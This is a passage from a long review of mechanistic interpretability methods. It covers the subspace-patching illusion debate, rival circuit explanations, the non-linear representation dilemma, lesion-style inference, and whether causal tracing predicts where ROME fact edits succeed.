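| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average, and a negative figure means the patch improved its performance. For the residual stream, the null space is the set of directions that do not affect the name movers' queries.

The MLP direction behaves like the false direction in the toy network. It loses most of its effect when its null-space part is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly improves the model's answers instead of making them worse. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when its null-space part is removed.

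Further experiments in the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper support this reading. Without a patch, the MLP's output barely distinguishes the two name orders along the direction that moves the name movers' attention. After the patch, it distinguishes them strongly, but in the opposite sense. The researchers also repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, adding only the change that the patch made in its output to the real MLP's output. They found a direction with an even stronger effect. The random MLP could not have learned to pass on the position of a name, so such a direction exists because of where the layer sits in the network, not because of what it has learned.

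Makelov and colleagues expect the effect to be common. Whenever two components communicate through the residual stream, an MLP between them receives the signal even if it doesn't use it, and its wide hidden layer usually preserves the information. Some pattern of hidden activity can also write that signal back to the stream through the MLP's output weights. A search can combine the direction that carries the information with the one that writes the signal, producing a direction that changes the model's output when patched. In GPT-2 XL, they found a stronger version of the effect for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and they link it to how some methods edit facts.

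### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises, so the disagreement is not between two hostile groups.

Their main objection is that the null-space test would reject even the plainly correct direction in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), as an illusion. That direction has a large null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5.

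They also think the result in GPT-2 small is too weak to need explaining. They had found far higher interchange intervention accuracies in Alpaca, and they interpret an accuracy of 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". The fall in the logit difference doesn't persuade them, because a model that barely prefers the right answer can lose half of that preference without changing its behaviour. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

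More broadly, they argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation shouldn't be expected to avoid those directions. What Makelov and colleagues found would then be a fact about the network's geometry. They add that comparing how strongly activations vary along two directions gives correlational evidence, which can't by itself show which direction has a causal role. They also object that each direction in the factual experiments was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may have captured nothing more general than "return the other answer".

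### Checking the arithmetic

The figure of 1.8 comes from a mistake in the calculation. The formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.2. Using it unscaled makes the patch a fifth of the size it should be, so the output rises by 0.8 instead of 4.

The unit vector in the same direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. Patching along it gives

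$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \cdot \frac{(0, 2, 1)}{\sqrt{5}} = (1, 1.6, 1.8),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. The correct direction therefore passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling the vectors to length 1 would make the supposed illusion larger, but it removes it completely. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching along the subspace spanned by the row-space part, which requires the unit vector.

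Even with the correction, the toy network doesn't work as a demonstration of the test, because the false direction passes too. The network has a single output, so its row space has one dimension, and every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part once that part is scaled to length 1. With the unscaled vectors, the false direction would have given 2.6 and looked better than the correct one. With the scaled vectors, patching gives 5 for both directions, so this network can't be used to settle the dispute.

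The false direction instead fails the test if the first two units count as one component and the third as a separate route around it. That component's output weights are (0, 2), so the row-space part of the false direction is just the second unit, which never varies. Patching along that unit leaves the output at 1. This division is closer to GPT-2 small, where the signal from the S-inhibition heads can bypass the MLP through the residual stream.

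Mathematics alone doesn't favour that division. Someone could describe the same three-unit network with new axes, one of which is the "false" direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The other two lie along (1, −1, 2), which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and (1, −1, −1), which affects the output but never varies. In these terms, the original third unit is the suspicious combination:

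$$(0, 0, 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -1, 2) - \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -1, -1).$$

Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for the toy network are artificial for this reason. They point out that the same trick in a real transformer would require new axes that mix an MLP's hidden units with activations elsewhere in the network. Their case assumes that the MLP is a unit in its own right, which is reasonable because the architecture gives the layer its own inputs, non-linear function and output weights.

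### What survives on each side

Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can be genuine and still have a large null-space part. In the toy network, that part accounts for four fifths of the squared length of (0, 0, 1). They are also right that a search that flips 4% of predictions is not convincing evidence of where the model stores a variable. Their own search gave about the same results, roughly 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups agree about which location matters.

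However, a high accuracy threshold is not enough to rule out false directions, because the one in the toy network scores 100%. The effect in GPT-2 small was not negligible either. Wu and colleagues' example starts from a near tie, whereas GPT-2 small normally makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, a logit difference of 3.5. Cutting that difference by 46.7% lowers the ratio to between six and seven. As Makelov and colleagues argue, several components usually share a signal, and three contributions of this size would be enough to reverse the answer.

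The evidence from GPT-2 small is also independent of the toy network, and it includes two interventions as well as correlations. Neither intervention, patching the whole layer or searching an MLP with random weights, gave the result one would expect if the MLP normally passed on the signal. The layer might instead contain two genuine signals that cancel each other out until a patch disturbs one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their argument about MLPs would then imply such a perfectly balanced pair in nearly every layer between two communicating components.

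All of this is compatible with calling the effect a fact about geometry. The network's geometry permits a route from the MLP direction to the answer, and the patch shows that the route works. This is good evidence that changing the direction can change the answer, but poor evidence that GPT-2 small uses the direction to determine which position the name movers avoid. Much of the argument over the word "illusion" comes from confusing these two claims.

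### Testing the route on ordinary inputs

To find out whether a network normally uses a route, researchers have to test the route without relying on the patch that revealed it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a mechanism, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before calling the evidence stronger.

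Suppose a researcher finds a direction in an MLP that changes "Rome" to "Paris" when she patches it from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. She can first run both prompts without a patch and record what the MLP writes to the residual stream. If the MLP normally carries information about the landmark, its output should already differ between the prompts in the way the patch relies on. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction passed a similar check. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose output along that direction differed between the two name orders.

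Wu and colleagues would point out that a difference in output is only a correlation, so she also needs to intervene on the route. Ablating the direction is not enough. In the toy network, removing the false direction from $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is zero for every $x$. The ablation destroys the behaviour by activating the dormant unit, but the result would seem to confirm that the network needed the false direction.

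The researcher can learn more by replacing the MLP's entire output on the Eiffel Tower prompt with its output on the Colosseum prompt. If the model depends on this route, "Paris" should lose some of its lead over "Rome". If nothing changes, the model may not use the route, or another component may be compensating. She can check for compensation by holding the later components at their original outputs. She can also repeat the original patch while holding the MLP's output at its ordinary value. Any effect that disappears must have passed through the MLP, and she can compare the MLP's output during the successful patch with its output on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

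There would be strong evidence for a natural route if the MLP's output already differed between the unpatched prompts, replacing that output weakened the right answer, and the patch produced roughly the MLP's output on the Eiffel Tower prompt. It would be more likely that the patch had opened a dormant pathway if the patch worked but the unpatched outputs hardly differed and replacing them had no effect, even with later components held fixed. Searching for an equally effective direction in an MLP with random weights would further test that conclusion.

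## Can passing every test still leave rival explanations?

Two explanations might pass every test so far and still contradict each other. For each, the circuit would reproduce the network's output, swaps would have the effects its algorithm predicts, and the patches would use routes that the network uses on ordinary inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rival explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate.

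### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. If the inputs are $x$ and $y$, one way to build XOR from simpler logic gates is "$x$ or $y$, but not both". Another is "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$". A mechanistic explanation should identify the gates this network uses and the neurons that implement them.

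Researchers often find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, where the labels had to fit the activations and follow from the labels of earlier neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

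Some of these readings come from how a researcher decides which activations count as "on". For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if she counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if she sets the cut-off at 1.5. Her choice restricts how she can label later neurons, but it may still leave several options.

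Researchers can instead start with an algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables, as in causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried just two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 alignments with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, counting only those that were not part of a larger perfect alignment. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so a researcher who tested only one would have had no sign that the other fit equally well.

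Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network.

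Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect, with the number of explanations falling as the number of gates rose from one to four. Beyond four, the change was no longer significant. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. The result is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but they also have far more capacity.

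Other features of the experiment make rival explanations unusually easy to find. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. Circuits also count as different even if only a single idle connection separates them, so the totals exaggerate the number of distinct explanations. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. The whole network has at least that many only if its earlier layers, which were too big to search, also contain a valid circuit. The researchers accept that large models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

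*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternative circuits in three families of pre-trained language models answering ordinary questions. It tests every subset of the small group of neurons that a typical experiment would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Non-uniqueness therefore also occurs outside toy networks, but its extent seems to vary from prompt to prompt.

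### Matching any network to any algorithm

The XOR experiments used simple alignments, in which certain neurons stand for a variable and ranges of their activation stand for its values. Researchers who study larger models usually re-describe a layer's activations in new coordinates first. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if this re-description can be any reversible function, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for its task, with perfect agreement on every swap.

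The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable its own coordinate, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

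These conditions are fairly mild. The researchers prove that the second almost certainly holds for a newly initialised transformer, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in some language models, though evidence suggests it rarely does.

The main idea is to build the answers into the map. Suppose an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task has one internal variable, the order of the names. The researcher gives every prompt a code number and chooses coordinates that each reveal the code on their own. The first coordinate stands for the variable. She then copies the first coordinate from prompt 7 into prompt 3, so that it holds code 7 while the rest hold code 3. No ordinary prompt produces this combination, so the map can assign it to any unused activation. Suppose the algorithm predicts "Mary" for prompt 3's names in prompt 7's order. By the third assumption, some activation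 makes the network output "Mary", so she assigns the combination to that activation. Once she has done this for every swap, the algorithm's predictions are all correct.

This works because there are far more real-numbered activations than prompts, so the researcher never runs out of unused ones. The perfect score is no evidence of how the network handles the order of names, because she used the algorithm to choose which activation each swap would produce. Sutter and colleagues call such a map an extreme form of overfitting.

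The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but the researchers also trained flexible maps and found that they could learn something similar. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the "Mary and John" task. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm aligned with models of every size, and it aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models that had learned nothing. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because they don't solve the task, so this evidence is purely experimental.

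The maps sometimes failed. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, one algorithm scored about 50% with every map the researchers used, probably because even their most flexible map was too small. On the "Mary and John" task, a map trained with one set of names scored poorly when tested with another. A map that passes on new prompts with familiar names may therefore still be overfitted, and testing it with held-out names can expose this.

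### How complex a map to allow

A linear map, which roughly just rotates the activations, leaves much less room for overfitting. In the largest Pythia model, linear alignments improved during training at about the same time as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the linear results look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it too may have learned part of the task.

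Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that networks store variables linearly, and they will miss a real mechanism if a network doesn't. But if they allow any map, they will find mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow between these extremes. Researchers who train probes never settled a similar argument about how complex a probe may be.

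Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that linear maps have worked well so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pre-trained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations of causal variables. Neuroscientists also tend to use linear maps between brains and models, and some consider even linear maps too permissive.

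*Parasite Features* (2026) supports the more cautious neuroscientists. It shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into a false variable that imitates the hypothesized one. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. Even a single direction scored 100% through the wrong pathway in the toy network with a dormant unit. Requiring linearity also doesn't rule out the rival explanations in the XOR network, because they didn't need an elaborate map. Restricting the maps is still worthwhile because it makes a high score harder to get, but it doesn't make the explanation unique.

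### What a random network can rule out

A cheap check is to run the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. If the researcher analyses $B$ random networks, and $r$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained network's score, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If all of them match it, the p-value is 1. This would happen if every random network reached 100% on the "Mary and John" task with a flexible map, and the trained network's perfect score would then be no evidence of a learned mechanism.

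The paper's examples use probes and involve no interventions. Probes could classify the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a language model, far better than chance. But no layer's result was statistically significant when compared with 100 random versions of BERT. When probes classified parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. Much of the information was already in the embeddings and remained after passing through random layers. In a third test, the last layers of a Pythia model encoded the locations of places better than the control.

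A control that randomises every weight tests whether training mattered at all. One that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the later layers tests whether training those layers added anything. Neither control can distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and both fail on the randomised ones.

### Unstable circuits and stricter tests

Circuits can also differ because the search for them is unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuits vary with minor experimental choices, citing Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's study of variance in EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate which connections matter. The type of ablation can matter as much. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

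If two samples of prompts give two different circuits, one circuit may be wrong, and more data should reveal which. The disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that the network has several valid circuits. But if both circuits fit perfectly on all the data, more prompts of the same kind won't help researchers choose between them. Researchers can tell these cases apart by testing each circuit on the prompts used to find the other, which is more informative than only reporting how much the circuits overlap.

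Stricter tests can rule out more rival explanations, but in a redundant network there may be no circuit that passes all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. Suppose that two units, A and B, both copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone reproduces the output exactly, but it fails the knockout test because B can still do the task when A is removed. B alone fails for the same reason. A and B together pass the knockout test but fail the test of whether each connection matters, because removing either unit alone doesn't change the output.

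Wang and colleagues' older criteria handle this network better because they involve combinations of ablations. A alone fails completeness, and the set of A and B passes minimality because each unit matters once the other is gone.

### Choosing the better explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A circuit may compute XOR on its own, but a researcher who calls it *the* mechanism also implies that the other neurons don't matter. If ablating or patching those neurons changes the output, the explanation is incomplete. This requirement rules out many rival explanations that pass only because nobody tests them on the rest of the network.

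Another response is to treat the quality of an explanation as evidence, as scientists do elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, open with a real dispute, in which two research groups analysed the same algorithmic task and apparently gave valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. To choose between such rivals, they collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important:

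- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description or the shortest program that generates it.
- Fruitfulness, which is success at predicting data that nobody used to build the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that a small change to the explanation would make it worse.

They define the last of these with a score,

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

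where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. This penalises ad hoc additions, but when two rivals both fit the data perfectly, the first term is the same for both and only complexity can separate them.

Complexity is a poor way to choose between explanations of XOR. "$x$ or $y$, but not both" takes four operations: an OR, two ANDs and a NOT. "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$" takes five, because it needs a second NOT. If negating a gate's input doesn't count as a separate operation, both take three. The ranking therefore depends on a counting rule that has nothing to do with the network. Méloux and colleagues also found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments.

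Preferring the simplest explanation can favour a wrong one. In the network with two copying units, the simplest circuits that work are A alone and B alone, though both units affect the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that swapping A and B leaves this network unchanged, so any preference that treats the two units alike must rank the two circuits equally.

Fruitfulness is more useful because it depends on new results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations poorly on it. They also rate them poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time and rarely look for principles that cover several. They are more hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum level of performance for the model. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof. Researchers could then compare rival explanations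 on a common scale, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

Pragmatists can accept several explanations, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is reasonable when the explanations agree on everything a researcher wants to predict. It is less reasonable if she plans to edit the network, because two explanations that place the same gate in different neurons imply different edits.

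### Whether the rivals really conflict

Some rival explanations describe the same computation in more or less detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that changing the level of abstraction produces other interpretations. For example, "This layer adds two digits" and a list of what each of its neurons does can both be true.

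Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of harmless variety by holding the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed. They call two explanations incompatible if the explanations name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but this definition is too broad. The invented neuron is above 0.5 exactly when $x$ or $y$ is 1, and above 1.5 exactly when both are, so both statements about it are true. They conflict only if each researcher adds that later neurons use her distinction and ignore the other. Similarly, if two explanations place one algorithm in different locations, the network may just contain a working copy in each.

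*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally distinct circuits implement identical functions in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity*, however, tested its circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to measure in each case whether two circuits amount to one explanation, and counting the heads the circuits share isn't enough.

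This challenges Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique. The XOR results show that some common tests can't pick out one explanation, but there could still be only one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a stricter standard than those tests, requiring a faithful explanation to closely match the activations at every layer. The description "counts how many inputs are 1" meets this standard better than "OR gate" or "AND gate" because only it predicts all three values of the invented neuron.

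Comparing an algorithm's variables with a network's activations requires a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Their result also weakens the argument that a false explanation could pass many precise tests only by a great coincidence, since it could pass because the map already contains the answers. The claim that one explanation is uniquely best is most defensible once researchers have fixed the level of description and the permitted maps, but even if it is true, they may not have found that explanation.

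### Experiments that separate the rivals

The network with two copying units shows how researchers can choose between explanations that fit equally well. On ordinary inputs, three explanations make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that setting one unit at a time is enough to tell them apart:

| | Input is 0 | Input is 1 | Input is 0, A set to 1 | Input is 0, B set to 1 |
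|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Either A or B is enough" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the first two explanations fails when the researcher changes the unit it leaves out. Further experiments can only shorten the list of explanations that are always right. Researchers could test the XOR network the same way, by intervening on the neurons that one perfect alignment includes and another ignores. If both sets of neurons matter, each explanation may describe part of a redundant mechanism.

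However, A and B always agree on ordinary inputs, so the decisive experiments, which set only one of them to 1, create a combination that the model never normally encounters. A critic could say that the results show only what the model could do, and nothing about how it normally operates. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a similar case, in which a model has two inputs that always match but uses only one of them. An explanation that names the unused input as the cause still counts as a valid causal abstraction, but fails as soon as someone supplies inputs that differ.

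A commenter proposed adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism. The author is right if the aim is to know which input the model uses. But the condition is enough for someone who only wants to predict what the model does while the inputs match, as long as somebody checks that they still match.

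If researchers write out both algorithms in full, a computer can compare their predictions before anyone runs the network, which makes it easier to choose a useful experiment. Suppose one researcher thinks a neuron in an XOR network holds "$x$ or $y$", as part of "$x$ or $y$, but not both". Another thinks it holds "$x$ without $y$", as part of "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$". Both predict that swapping in the neuron's activation from the input (1, 0) will change the output on (0, 0) from 0 to 1, so that swap can't distinguish the two explanations. Swapping in the activation from (0, 1) can, because the first researcher predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0.

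In a large model, rival explanations may differ only in how often they predict the right output, and small differences take many runs to detect. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested claims about a recurrent network and several small language models, and found that the number of runs needed rose with roughly the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference required about four times as many runs.

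## Does knowing where an effect occurs tell us what the component does?

Suppose researchers agree that head H matters to a model's answers about landmarks. This is a location claim, and it leaves open what H computes, which is the subject of a role claim. Neuroscientists have argued about inferring role from location for more than a century, because brain damage was long their best evidence of what the parts of the brain do.

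### Lesions and dissociations

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who understood much of what people said to him but could say little except "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and inferred that speech depends on that region. When damage impairs one ability and spares another, as in this patient, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation.

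A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, because one task may be harder than the other. If speaking and understanding draw on the same resource but speaking needs more of it, moderate damage to that resource could impair only speech. Similarly, ablating an attention head might lower a model's score on a hard task but not on an easy one, even if the model uses the head for both.

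A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but understood little, and whose damage was further back in the brain. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, since speaking can't be both harder and easier than understanding. Many neuropsychologists therefore took double dissociations as strong evidence of separate systems.

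Critics replied that a single system can also produce double dissociations. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut reported the effects of damaging an artificial neural network that read words. Damage in one place mainly impaired its reading of abstract words and damage in another mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones, though neither place was devoted to one kind of word. Brains also reorganise after an injury, so a patient's remaining abilities may partly reflect functions that the surviving tissue has taken over.

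### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that people already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and games consoles. The "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the machine could still draw the first frame of each game.

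| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from these results alone that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Even a double dissociation wouldn't show that a part is specific to one game. Suppose that Donkey Kong starts only if the adder can carry from the third binary digit, and Space Invaders starts only if it can carry from the fifth. Breaking each of these parts of the adder separately would then stop a different game, although both parts only do arithmetic.

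Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. Jonas and Kording displayed five of the transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but they knew that none of the five directly helped set it. Many labels for attention heads similarly start from the observation that a head is active on a certain kind of input.

The comparison with language models is limited. Starting a game involves many operations, and Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating just one. Interpretability researchers get some of that control by patching between matched prompts. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a component needed for only one task is not necessarily specialised for that task.

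### Where a model stores a fact

The best-known attempt to infer what a language model's components do from where an effect occurs concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used causal tracing, adding noise to "Space Needle" and then restoring the original activations at one position and layer at a time.

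Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers receive an encoding of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. This hypothesis covers both where the effect occurs and what the MLPs do there.

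They tested it by editing the weights, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, as a lookup table, in which a key vector $k$ for the subject retrieves a value $v = Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers take the key for "Space Needle", $k_*$, search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace the matrix with

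$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

Here $C$ is calculated from the keys the layer receives on ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the old key now retrieves the new value.

After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new false answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

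### Tracing barely predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, and averages can agree even if tracing picks the wrong layer for most individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore looked one by one at 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it separately at nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer.

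If tracing finds where a fact is and editing works best there, a larger tracing effect should go with a more successful edit. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variance in ROME's success each factor could explain:

| Predictor | Variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
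| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left few differences for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that put noise on the subject, as causal tracing does.

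### What went wrong

Causal tracing may have put the facts in the wrong place. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle layers hardly stood out when they replaced the subject instead of adding noise to it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowledgeDebugger* that the peak also moves with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, they traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third version. These are only a few case studies, and the model may use different layers for different wordings, but in that case no single layer is the place to look for the fact.

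A successful edit may also be poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. In ROME's formula, the old value $Wk_*$ cancels out, so the edited layer returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ whatever it returned before. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that never held the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain how such an edit could work through a dormant pathway. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from many others. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

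An example from Benz and colleagues suggests that a model can retrieve an edited fact in an unusual way. After each layer, they read off the model's top candidates for the next word. On "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model had "South", for South Africa, as its top candidate only from layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. This is a single case, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit simply replaced one entry in the table the model normally uses.

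In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact, whereas editing measures where changing the weights can alter the answer. To separate the two, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted invented facts in a 7-billion-parameter model through weights they had chosen, so they knew the right location. A score for locating the facts reached 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then tried to make the model forget the facts by changing either its main weights or a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The adapter was the better choice for 35 of 36 facts, but the better choice matched the fact's actual location for only 17, a mismatch that a mistaken location can't explain.

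An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to location. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. Tracing identified the same early-to-middle MLP site in both. One-token edits worked in both, but edits with longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. The researchers had calculated each edit with the whole answer masked, whereas the models had to use it with the answer partly filled in. Including partly filled answers in the calculation restored most of the performance.

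All three explanations probably have some truth in them, but the second most weakens the original argument. If a fact can be written into a layer that never stored it, successful editing there adds little to the evidence that the layer stored the fact. *Where Identity Lives (2026)*, a study of making models forget particular people, therefore separates causal involvement from editable storage and supplements tracing with tests on the weights, including transplanting them.

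### When a role predicts which edits will last

Other work suggests that claims about what a component does can be useful for editing a model even where effect sizes are not. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguished components that look up a fact from components that later extract it and format it as an answer. They expected edits to the extraction step to be fragile, because the old fact would remain in the model and a different kind of question could still bring it out.

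The researchers tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Edits confined to the lookup MLPs held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. Edits placed according to effects on the output often did no better than updating the whole model.

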